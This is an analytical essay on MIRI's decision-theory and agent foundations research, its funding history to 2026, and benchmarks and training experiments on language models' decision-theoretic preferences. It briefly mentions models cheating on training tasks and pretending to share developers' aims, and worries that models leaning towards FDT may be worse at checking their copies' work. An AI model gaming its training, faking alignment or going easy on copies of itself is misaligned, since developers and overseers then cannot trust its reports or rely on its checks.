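MIRI's original plan carried a different danger. A reply in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* defines success as building a Friendly AI. As late as October 2013, Karnofsky asked in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* whether MIRI should aim mainly to build its own Friendly AI or to produce work that anyone could use.

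Carl Shulman, a former MIRI researcher, had defended the idea of a small team because it could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai asked how a team could meet such a standard. A Friendly AI would depend on many philosophical assumptions, some of which might become permanent features of the world it created, yet philosophers had fully solved virtually none of their significant problems. Dai took an "outside view", judging the project by the record of similar ones, and thought the team was very unlikely to get everything right.

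A commenter replied that philosophy's record looks worse than it is because people stop calling a subject philosophy once they have solved its problems. Dai thought this had happened mainly with problems whose answers people could check by proof or experiment. The problems in designing a Friendly AI didn't seem to be of that kind.

Yudkowsky expected the answers to be short, perhaps no more than a page each, once people had cleared up their confusion. The failures of academic philosophers didn't discourage him, because they approached the problems in ways he would never consider. He would have been more nervous if Gary Drescher, whose solution to the problem of free will matched his own, had spent decades failing at the next problem. Dai replied that a short answer can still be hard to find. Mathematicians don't know whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can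 quickly check, although the answer is just yes or no.

Dai feared that Yudkowsky would solve the problems "incorrectly while thinking" he had solved them correctly, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Yudkowsky often said that he had solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, but Dai had found his solution unsatisfactory. The inventors of Bayesian decision theory had also missed problems that other people found later.

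Small errors of confidence can add up. Suppose a design relies on ten independent assumptions. A team that is 99% sure of each will think the whole design has about a 90% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰). If each assumption has a 95% chance of being right, the true figure is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If the consequences would be permanent, the team might go ahead at 90% but not at 60%.

Another commenter doubted that anyone had to solve these problems before building human-level AI, and asked for a single example. Dai said he couldn't give one because each design would raise its own problems. This answer weakens his case against AI in general, but his case against MIRI's plan remains strong because that plan did depend on getting the philosophy right.

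A research team that keeps its work secret is less likely to help careless developers, but it is more prone to false confidence because fewer critics can find its mistakes. Dai could consistently worry about both risks, since he preferred that people not try to build a Friendly AI until they had become more capable.

MIRI never carried out the plan, so nobody knows whether the team would have stopped in time. The objection applies more to people who act on a theory than to research that looks for faults in it. Today the corresponding mistake would be a company releasing a dangerous system because a partial theory seemed to show it was safe. There is no known case of this involving decision theory.

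### What language models learn from the discussion

Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, and current models can explain Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory (FDT). Models might also learn from this text how an AI could cooperate with its copies, or that people expect AI systems to do so.

Training text influences how models behave more generally. In a footnote, Ngo quotes a writer who attributes the default worldview of most language models to the mostly recent internet text they learned from. The writer points out that models have different worldviews when they are trained on different text or when developers deliberately train them to take another view.

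None of this shows that training on texts about decision theory changes a model's choices. Researchers can measure which theory a model favours, but that preference may come from another part of its training. A model that can describe functional decision theory accurately doesn't necessarily follow it. Texts about the theory also contain objections to it, which the model can learn.

Keeping new research private wouldn't remove older material such as Newcomb's problem, which has been in print since 1969. Someone with an unusually risky result could ask developers to leave it out of their training data, but couldn't ensure that they all did.

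### Is other alignment research safer?

A donor who refused to fund decision theory because of these dangers would presumably fund other AI safety work, which has dangers of its own. Ngo argues in "Pragmatism and Pessimization" that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He uses "pessimization" to mean people producing the opposite of their stated goals.

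One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model that could browse the internet. Several researchers motivated by alignment worked on it, partly because they thought a model would be more honest if it could look things up. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code as well as techniques from InstructGPT. A former member of the WebGPT team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, because it brought many billions of dollars into the field.

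Ngo gives similar examples from the other companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a way to study alignment, but Ngo points out that its researchers had to build one before they could align it.

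Ngo criticizes researchers for justifying their work by its supposed marginal effects. He argues that these effects are so hard to estimate that people could use them to defend almost anything they already wanted to do. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

Christiano disputes the importance of training with human feedback. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo cites InstructGPT's success against a much larger model, but accepts that the result might be considerably exaggerated because OpenAI trained InstructGPT to please the people who judged it.

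Marks agreed that alignment research had often made AI more profitable and so attracted investment, but he thought Ngo had neglected the benefits. He said that current systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that they produce a written record of their reasoning that people can monitor. Ngo attributed most of these benefits to luck and didn't think anyone could reliably work out what would have happened without the research.

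Other commenters thought companies would have built such systems anyway. One put the acceleration at two to four years at most. Some also defended early progress, arguing that AI improves more slowly when developers have less computing power, which gives people longer to respond to dangerous systems. Ngo objected that this argument had helped justify speeding up nearly everything AI development needs. When someone pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised an early paper on training with human feedback, Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet.

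Even if Marks is right that the benefits were larger, the evidence of capability gains is much stronger for this research than for decision theory. Ngo can name products that used the techniques. One commenter also argued that companies have a commercial reason to fix obvious faults in their systems, so safety researchers who fix them sooner may mostly speed up development. Companies have much less reason to study how an agent should reason about copies of itself, so research on that question is less likely to shorten the time available for safety work.

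This advantage could shrink if the theory became useful. Ngo hopes to use agent foundations to align neural networks. To do that, researchers would have to learn something about how those networks reason and choose, and developers could use the same knowledge to make them more capable. Funders could reasonably support the work now and ask researchers to review particular results before publishing, taking more care with a method that improves a real system than with another variant of Newcomb's problem.

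## How money and staff moved away from the work, 2017 to 2026

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved its main effort elsewhere in 2017, though a smaller team continued the work until June 2024. By 2026, when Ngo hoped to use agent foundations to align neural networks, MIRI no longer employed a team to work on it. MIRI's reasons for letting the team go matter to other funders because few people knew the work better than those at MIRI.

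### The second line of research

MIRI was short of money in 2016. It reported that its fundraiser that year raised $589,248 from 251 donors, against a goal of $750,000, and said that donations over the winter would have an especially large effect on its hiring plans. Its budget then grew quickly, helped by a larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. MIRI was operating on about $2 million a year in 2016 and spent $7.7 million in 2020.

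In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to a new set of projects that involved much more engineering, and it published little about them. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

Soares was judging the projects that began in 2017, not agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. Even so, MIRI didn't make agent foundations its main focus again when the newer projects failed. Its leaders looked for other plans instead, and in late 2020 they began to scale back alignment research as a whole.

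### The turn to policy

In October 2023 Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive. Announcing the change, MIRI (2023) said that technical research was no longer its top priority. Bourgon explained in January 2024 that MIRI would mainly try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its second priority was explaining the danger to the public, and its third was research.

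Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI's leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had responded to their warnings better than they expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff, who now thought it more plausible that developers could, with few or no new ideas, build an AI able to destroy the world. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide ban on large training runs had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

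In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

One member of MIRI's staff disagreed with the new strategy. In a note to the announcement, they argued that the institute could contribute most in the longer run through research, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulators. A reader of the announcement feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work.

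### Demski's account

Before parting with the Agent Foundations team, MIRI's leaders considered changing its focus or making it an independent group that would raise its own money and use MIRI's legal and financial structure. They decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that these discussions, followed by job hunting and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

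Demski had no funding yet, so he invited readers to support him through the subscription site Patreon. The highest level he offered at first was $50. One commenter suggested adding a level of $10,000 a month, which would pay a full researcher's salary. He added a $500 level, and someone promptly took it.

Demski intended to continue with much the same research, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. In his main project, which he called "tiling agents", he studied when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe, even if it changes everything else. This continues MIRI's earlier work on Vingean reflection. Since the agent can't predict its successor's actions in detail, it has to rely on something more general, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. Demski also wanted to find conditions under which people could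 justifiably trust an AI. The aim of preserving safety properties goes back to Yudkowsky's seed AI of 2001, but justified trust would matter for any very capable system, including a trained one.

He also said that working in secret had left him somewhat burned out. There had always been an idea at MIRI that a good enough result would make something happen, but it was unclear to him what. He thought secrecy slowed research considerably by depriving researchers of feedback, though some of his colleagues disagreed. If he was right, MIRI's slow progress after 2018 makes the subject look somewhat less tractable than it would be for people who publish.

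### Money, time or lost faith

A shortage of money doesn't explain why MIRI let the team go. At the end of 2024, MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve and to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. Suppose that keeping five researchers would have cost another $1 million a year. Its reserves would then have lasted

$16 million ÷ $7.75 million a year ≈ 2.1 years

MIRI aims for at least two years of reserves, so it could have paid for the team and still met its target. During the discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said the institute seldom had a fixed sum to divide and usually asked whether a project was worth doing before looking for money.

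It doesn't seem to have changed direction to please donors, either. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, and in its 2024 update it said it didn't know how many of the funders of its alignment research would also pay for policy work.

Lack of time fits MIRI's statements better. MIRI said that alignment research, both its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Dai had left the question of counterfactuals open in 2009, and someone who saw no answer 14 years later and expected advanced AI in another nine years had good reason to doubt that theorists would finish in time.

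But MIRI would have had a reason to keep the team if time had been the only problem, because it was campaigning for a halt to AI development, which would give theorists more time. A LessWrong user raised this objection and asked why MIRI wouldn't at least lend administrative support to research that people would need during a halt. A MIRI staff member answered that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though the staff member personally thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI was still sponsoring some other alignment research, so its leaders were not abandoning technical work in general.

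Bourgon said that Soares and Yudkowsky, MIRI's most senior researchers, had also come to believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to become more intelligent first, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and then solve the problem. On this view, a halt would be valuable mainly because it would give time for that. The LessWrong user had anticipated this reply and argued that more intelligent successors would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

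The final decision is therefore best explained by a loss of faith in what further research would achieve, although forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon made slow progress look much worse. At least one MIRI employee remained proud of the work already done. In the 2025 discussion, the employee who described MIRI's budgeting stressed that they were giving a personal opinion and called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". They said that it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

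A donor can't learn much from this praise about whether the theory made AI safer. The same employee called another research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. A sceptical reader had asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how the institute could tell. The employee listed successes and failures but admitted having no comparison that would help an outsider judge future projects.

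### Who does the work now

Money helps explain why no similar team replaced MIRI's. A LessWrong user drafted an open letter against the closure, but after talking to the researchers decided that the team would be better off in its own organisation, where it could set its own agenda and raise its own money. Another user thought a new organisation might attract funders who disliked MIRI's politics. But the researchers had not agreed on a leader or an agenda, and some people thought they should not try to, because independent exploration might be more productive.

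The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied on behalf of several former MIRI researchers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on existential risk, but received only relatively small amounts. Someone involved with the network still wanted a proper institution to emerge, but thought the researchers would probably keep applying for money separately.

Some people have since joined the field. Ngo took up agent foundations in about 2024, after dismissing it for most of his first five years in AI safety. Academics such as Wyeth and Hutter work on related problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk, however, has moved most of its effort to language models and bargaining.

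The researchers have dispersed, so no single staff list shows how many there are. The table compares the effect of adding one person to agent foundations with that of adding one to alignment research as a whole. The first column contains guesses. The 300 is the estimate Aschenbrenner cited in 2023, and the 1,000 allows for growth since then.

| People in agent foundations | Growth from adding one | Compared with adding one to 300 | Compared with adding one to 1,000 |
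|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30 times as large | 100 times as large |
| 20 | 5% | 15 times as large | 50 times as large |
| 50 | 2% | 6 times as large | 20 times as large |

If 20 people work on agent foundations and 300 on alignment, a newcomer does more good in agent foundations as long as its combined score for scale and tractability is more than a fifteenth of the score for alignment research in general. Someone who shared Dewey's doubts might well still rate agent foundations above that threshold.

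The advantage is smaller than it looks. Researchers who have to raise their own money have less time for research, and if grant applications took up half of a newcomer's year, the factor of 15 would fall to 7.5. The field is also small partly because an organisation that had supported it for a decade lost hope in it. A funder who therefore cut their estimate of tractability to a tenth would reduce the factor to 0.75 and prefer other alignment work. A commenter on Ngo's history of the field thought that the failure to find a physics-like theory of intelligence proved little because so few people had seriously tried, especially compared with the effort that had gone into deep learning. This is a reasonable argument against the largest cuts to that estimate.

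The numbers don't apply directly to decision theory. If only five of the 20 researchers work on it, adding one more person increases their number by 20%, but decision theory may account for much less than a quarter of the field's value.

### Did alignment researchers conform too much?

Ngo thinks the field became so small because alignment researchers tried too hard to fit in with machine learning. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), he wrote that Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, had made a significant mistake by pushing for engagement with machine learning's "ontology" (its basic concepts for describing AI). He developed the argument in his retrospective later that year.

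According to Ngo, science makes its greatest advances when new concepts replace old ones. Newton and Darwin developed theirs in books and letters over long periods, and could not have defended each step in a separate paper. Machine-learning researchers expect every paper to contain a proof or an experiment, which Ngo argues leads them to study whatever is easiest to test or prove. For example, reinforcement-learning theorists long concentrated on "tabular" problems, in which a program stores a separate value for every situation. Theorems are easier to prove in that setting, but capable systems have to generalise to situations they haven't met.

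Ngo thinks that as alignment researchers adopted these habits, they mostly stopped looking for principles that would still hold for superintelligent systems. A senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him that the best way to see whether the company was making progress was to use Claude and notice how aligned it was. Ngo regards this as engineering that may improve the current model, but he sees little reason to expect the improvement to carry over to a system far more capable than people.

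Ngo also blames funders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less than a tenth of its AI safety funding and gave OpenAI $30 million. Dewey had counted AI researchers' lack of support against MIRI's approach, but Ngo objects that most of them didn't yet take the risk from advanced AI seriously. He also cites Yudkowsky's later remark that it was a huge mistake not to spend more on alignment while the field was small and unproven, though Ngo isn't sure which years Yudkowsky meant.

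Ngo is right that people who had hardly looked at MIRI's problems were poor judges of how important those problems were. But more money for MIRI in 2017 might not have done much for agent foundations, because Open Philanthropy gave general support and MIRI moved its main effort that year to the projects that Soares later judged to have largely failed. Machine-learning researchers didn't impose that choice on MIRI. A funder who wanted to pay for decision theory would have had to restrict the grant to it.

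Ngo acknowledges that he has a stake in his conclusion because he now works on agent foundations. His complaint about easy proofs also applies to some of MIRI's own work. Barasz and colleagues could prove theorems about FairBot because they gave it perfect access to its opponent's source code and unlimited time to search for proofs.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo on LessWrong, argues that researchers probably could not have persuaded people to adopt a new way of thinking much sooner. New scientific concepts seldom displace old ones until an experiment favours them, as the Michelson–Morley experiment favoured Einstein's account of space and time over Newton's. Alignment researchers made their arguments long before any AI was capable enough to test them. Strong evidence came only with recent language models, some of which have cheated on their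 training tasks or pretended to share their developers' aims.

This is a good explanation of why most AI researchers weren't persuaded, but it doesn't excuse the funders. Open Philanthropy already took the risk seriously and could have paid for more theory without waiting for machine-learning researchers to approve of it.

### Wei Dai's answer

Ngo described the early LessWrong community as a beacon of intellectual clarity. Dai replied that this community had supported a plan to build a Friendly AI with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. He thought Ngo gave too little weight to how bad people, including MIRI's staff, are at strategy and philosophy, and put too much blame on the later influence of money and prestige.

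Ngo thought this sceptical argument could be used against almost any plan. Dai answered that he had used his scepticism only to decide where to look for mistakes, and had then found specific ones. The same scepticism had led him to refuse to invest in Anthropic. Ngo later accepted part of the criticism. In the second part of *What just happened*, he refers readers to Dai's comment for evidence that MIRI used the claim that aligning prosaic AI was hopeless to justify its own attempt to build AGI.

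Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, wrote that MIRI abandoned its plan to build a Friendly AI mainly because of new evidence about how hard alignment is, but that there had been good enough arguments against the plan from the beginning. He argued that a small team working quickly and in secret could not check its ideas properly. Cryptographers publish their security proofs so that rivals can attack them, and even so, people have broken widely used systems years later because a proof relied on a false assumption, for instance about what an attacker could do. Designing a Friendly AI is much harder and far less well understood. Dai considered it lucky that Yudkowsky's designs were nowhere near working, because he thought MIRI might well have destroyed the world otherwise.

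A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argued that somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway. The commenter thought the outcome of an international project would be no better than that of the MIRI of 2010, and probably much worse, because the project would face the same unsolved problems. The commenter also doubted that MIRI's plan had sped up the race much, since DeepMind pursued a very different kind of research and its founders probably didn't expect MIRI to succeed.

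Another commenter defended the attempt itself, arguing, much as Shulman had, that a team could refuse to build anything it hadn't checked thoroughly. The commenter compared this to cryptography, where many people overestimate the security of their own codes, but experts can still design codes that are probably secure and state what that security depends on. Dai replied that nobody seemed to have written down a sane and moral process for deciding when to go ahead, and that it was hard to see how such a process could be compatible with speed and secrecy.

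Dai's argument is stronger, because the commenter's safeguard relies on the judgement of the same small team whose overconfidence is the problem. But Dai's objection is much weaker against paying someone like Demski, who wants to hold more of his research discussions in public and plans to study when people can trust an AI.

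## What language models changed, 2021 to 2026

For most of the dispute, agents that meet their own copies or face accurate predictors were mainly hypothetical, so both sides had to argue from definitions. By 2026, anyone could give Newcomb's problem to a dozen capable language models and count the answers. Developers still don't write a decision theory into these systems, but researchers can measure which choices training produces, so part of the dispute is now empirical.

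### What reinforcement learners settle on

The first results concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that increasingly take the action with the highest estimated value. The environments respond to the learners' policy (the probabilities with which they pick each action) as well as to their actions.

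Self-driving cars face environments like this. Suppose a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers can't tell which. The careful days will probably look better, because fewer accidents make up for slower journeys. But if all cars of that type always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut them off. The cars' journeys then take much longer, and they lose some of the safety they gained.

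In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 5 units. The opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the learner's own probability of taking one box. The average rewards are:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to one-box with probability p = 1, which would give the learner 10. But two-boxing always looks better by 5, so if the learner settles on any policy, it settles on two-boxing and gets 5.

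Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if, once the agent has decided on it, no other choice looks better. Bell and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind, if it keeps trying every action, can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is two-boxing.

In the Death in Damascus puzzle, the best policy is to choose between the two cities by tossing a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't do this, so it keeps switching which city it favours. Learners that randomise more smoothly can do well. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is still worth 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and simulated learners reliably found this policy if their randomness faded slowly enough.

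The result for Newcomb's problem also depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, as in most textbook versions, the learner finds that one-boxing earns more money. Bell and colleagues thought their version was more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its acts while other people know the probabilities from its source code.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" (2021) studies simple learners and leaves policy-gradient methods, the kind that developers use on language models, for later work. It also suggests that most real situations are probably only partly Newcomb-like. For example, most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond to what the car does, not to its policy.

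Training a language model adds another complication, because people or other models often score its answers. Oesterheld (2019) had pointed out that two decision theories guide an agent trained this way, its own and the one its overseer uses to evaluate acts. For example, a rater who believes in two-boxing may reward an answer that recommends it without observing any actual payoff.

Some theorists want a different kind of learning agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage for agents that consider a range of probabilities and prepare for the worst of them. It presents Newcomb's problem as a case where both CDT and EDT misrepresent the causal structure of the environment. This work is closer to a working system than most of MIRI's results, though developers have shown no sign of building language models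 this way.

### Measuring what language models know and prefer

In December 2024 Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set of questions about predictions and copies for language models to answer. The set is now called DTBench and is maintained by a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. A typical question describes a situation and asks what EDT would recommend. There are 407 questions with correct answers, which a second expert checked, and random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as what it would do in that situation, and have no correct answers.

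The 2024 paper found that models that scored higher on the questions with correct answers, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box. Models have since improved a great deal. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the answers right. A developer can now ask a model what each theory recommends in a complicated case with copies, and will usually get the right answer.

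The link between ability and preference has persisted. Anthropic also found it and reported it in the system cards (the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. DTBench's developers later calculated the correlation between a model's score on the 407 questions and its tendency to reject CDT's answers on the other 130, where 1 would be a perfect match.

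| Models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 0.97 |
| OpenAI's | 0.55 |
| All developers' | 0.80 |
| All except Anthropic's | 0.78 |

Better reasoning may lead models away from CDT, but there are other possible explanations. Among Anthropic's main models, the preference against CDT correlates as strongly with release date as with general ability, so anything that changed steadily over those years could be the cause. People who discussed the figures suggested that Anthropic now trains on more text from LessWrong or influenced by it, and that other companies train on Claude's output. All models may also share the preference, with more capable ones making fewer mistakes in applying it. The developers tested this by grouping questions about the same scenario. General ability still predicted a model's preference after they accounted for how well it understood the scenario, so fewer mistakes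 are probably not the whole explanation.

If reasoning causes the trend, future models will probably continue it whatever developers do, but if training text causes it, a company could reverse it by accident.

DTBench rarely distinguishes EDT from FDT, so a high "EDT" score doesn't mean that a model favours EDT over FDT. When researchers asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct, each named FDT 100 times out of 100.

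Some attitude questions also measure other things. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's system card, Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. She called 16 of them "confounded". One was whether an AI assistant must warn its user after noticing that a program she wrote will learn to behave more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily agree with it. Cooper thought EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of the 17 remaining questions, so on those the model did depart from both.

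### What a stated preference is worth

A model's answer to a philosophical question may not predict what it does. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found that the leading models recommended one-boxing, but its pilot results suggested that they cooperated with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma less often. The two problems have nearly the same structure, so a model that understood why it should take one box would probably cooperate too. The post also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

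*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test of seven models in early 2026. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate puzzle about probability.) All seven took one box. The tester then asked whether they would still do so if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected values are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991

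Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010

At that accuracy, EDT and FDT both recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. Of the six models that answered, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Grok worked out roughly these figures and still took one box. None of the three theories supports that choice, though the post calls it more principled than DeepSeek's switch. Grok may have learned that one-boxing is the approved answer without learning when the argument for it fails. Claude also took one box, but it compared $1,001 with $1,000 as if the predictor were never wrong. Under EDT, one-boxing is correct if the accuracy is above about 99.95%.

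The test was small. The tester asked for each model's "personal" answer, and used two of the models through accounts that might have held saved preferences. But other evidence also suggests that the wording matters. The models in this test that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke, as FDT recommends, but Cooper reports that Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking in a disguised version of the problem in DTBench. In another informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes by default, but took one when prompted to ignore what most philosophers think.

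A leaning justifies more research only if it also affects something people care about. Redwood's researchers argue that AI systems that follow CDT would be worse at cooperating and easier for others to exploit, and that developers might train them towards CDT without noticing. By the time of the early-2026 test, an appeal for Redwood's project had raised $80,050 of its $800,000 goal. The post about that test calls the models' apparent preference for FDT very good news. That conclusion is premature, because models that prefer FDT may also be worse at checking the work of their own copies.

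### Training that changes the answer

Researchers have since shown that training can move a model towards CDT. They gave Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stories in which it plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself. Each instance gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each story and gave each answer its average score against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose eight of the 16 cooperate:

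Each cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) ÷ 15 ≈ −0.07

Each defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 1.07

The average is 0.5, so training favours defection. The same happens with any other mixture of answers. Training therefore pushes the model towards always defecting, which scores 0, although always cooperating would score 1.

Bell and colleagues had described this pattern in 2021, noting that when a learner plays a symmetric game against its own policy, a policy is ratifiable only if neither player could gain by changing alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means defecting. Their theorem covers a different type of learner, but the reasoning carries over, so decision theory correctly indicated here what a training method would do to a neural network. Shah had doubted in 2018 that MIRI's theories would explain trained systems, and the concept that helped in this case, ratifiability, came from academic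 philosophy and did not need UDT or logical induction.

The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. It became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and two switched the other way. In 20 attempts before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but it agreed 18 times afterwards.

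The researchers had designed the stories to produce the effect with few resources, and they thought it very unlikely that a company would train a model on games so close to the textbook case. Ordinary training with several agents might have a much weaker effect, or developers might easily override it. Nobody has measured either. But the experiment shows that a company could change a model's decision theory while training it for something else.

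Researchers could also help answer the question about outcomes by having the trained and untrained versions of Kimi each negotiate with its own copies, divide up work with them and review their code. If the two versions did equally well, the shift in attitudes would have little practical importance. If the trained version did much worse, developers would have a reason to measure decision-theoretic leanings before releasing a model.

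### Is existing theory enough to forecast AI behaviour?

People who follow this research still disagree about whether it shows a need for more theory. In the 2026 LessWrong thread where Dai reprinted Yudkowsky's exchange with Cohen, a user had asked why a seed AI couldn't repair its own decision theory.

One participant answered that decision theories are probably more like values than beliefs about facts. Intelligent agents with enough evidence should come to agree about physics, but they need not want the same things. Similarly, an agent that starts with CDT and one that starts with EDT will rewrite themselves into different agents.

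Another participant found this very hard to believe, and asked whether greater intelligence wouldn't at least lead an agent to cooperate with its copies. That depends on the copies, because a CDT agent edits itself to cooperate only with those that the edit can influence, and some may be too far away for any signal to reach. The second participant accepted that agreement wouldn't be complete, but compared the situation to probability theory, where people who start with different assumptions usually converge as they see more evidence, unless one of them has ruled out a possibility entirely.

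If the first participant is right, there may be no single correct theory for researchers to find. But the theory an AI starts with would matter more, because greater intelligence wouldn't correct it. The participant suggested building AI that avoids acts people might reject once they had thought more about decision theory, and that helps them do that thinking. Such an AI would need to recognise which of its acts depend on a disputed theory. Models that score 98% on DTBench may already be able to do this. The correlations in DTBench are only weak evidence for convergence, because the models learned from much of the same text.

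The second participant also argued that decision theory comes up in nearly every serious conversation about AI safety, and that people make bad predictions when they reason about copies the way most economists do. The first replied that this was a reason to learn the basic points. Predicting what AI systems will do, the first argued, requires only facts about existing theories, and a new theory that works well in extreme cases wouldn't help. The second answered that intelligent people still disagree about these supposedly basic points, which nobody has stated formally and which often decide the argument. The second added that mathematicians study extreme cases because they tend to be easier than ordinary ones.

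The experiment on Kimi supports the first participant's view, since anyone who knew the standard analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma could have predicted the direction of the change. The second participant has a better case on questions such as how similar two instances of a model must be before one should treat the other's choice as linked to its own. Two instances may have the same weights but different instructions, and researchers can run both many times to measure how often they act alike, which wasn't possible with MIRI's idealised agents. That measurement is enough for many safety purposes, but it doesn't settle how an instance that knows the result should take it into account when choosing.

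The two participants disagreed less about what to fund now than their argument suggests. Even the second no longer thought the subject was worth much of their own time, because thinking harder probably wouldn't lead to a quick breakthrough. They would have invested quite a lot in it in MIRI's position 15 years earlier, when it might still have turned out to be easy.

### Leaving the theory to AI

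The user who started the thread was thinking of a seed AI, but the same question applies to language models. If AI will soon do theoretical research better than people can, a funder has a reason to give decision theory lower priority now and spend the money on problems that can't wait.

Dai still hoped that AI would solve decision theory for itself, but in the thread he said there was a serious risk that it would do bad philosophy. He worried less about it choosing CDT than about it making a subtler mistake, such as simulating a rival for too long. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource, and each gets 5 if both compromise. The first simulates the second. If the second foresees this, it can commit to demanding most of the resource. The first sees the commitment in its simulation, gives way, and gets 2, less than if it had not run the simulation. An AI could make this mistake before it had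 worked out the decision theory needed to avoid it.

Cooper and colleagues provide some evidence of how good AI is at this kind of philosophy. Their index measures reasoning on questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, with three benchmarks, including DTBench. Another, the largest, asks models to judge 1,461 arguments against short position texts, and their ratings count as good if they match those of expert readers. The third checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for instance whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.

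The index runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100. Because experts disagree with one another about arguments, the researchers put the highest realistic score at about 91. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 in August 2026. DTBench makes up a fifth of the index. If Opus 5 does as well on it as Fable 5, which would be about 97 on this scale, its average on the other two benchmarks is

(73.6 − 0.2 × 97) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 68

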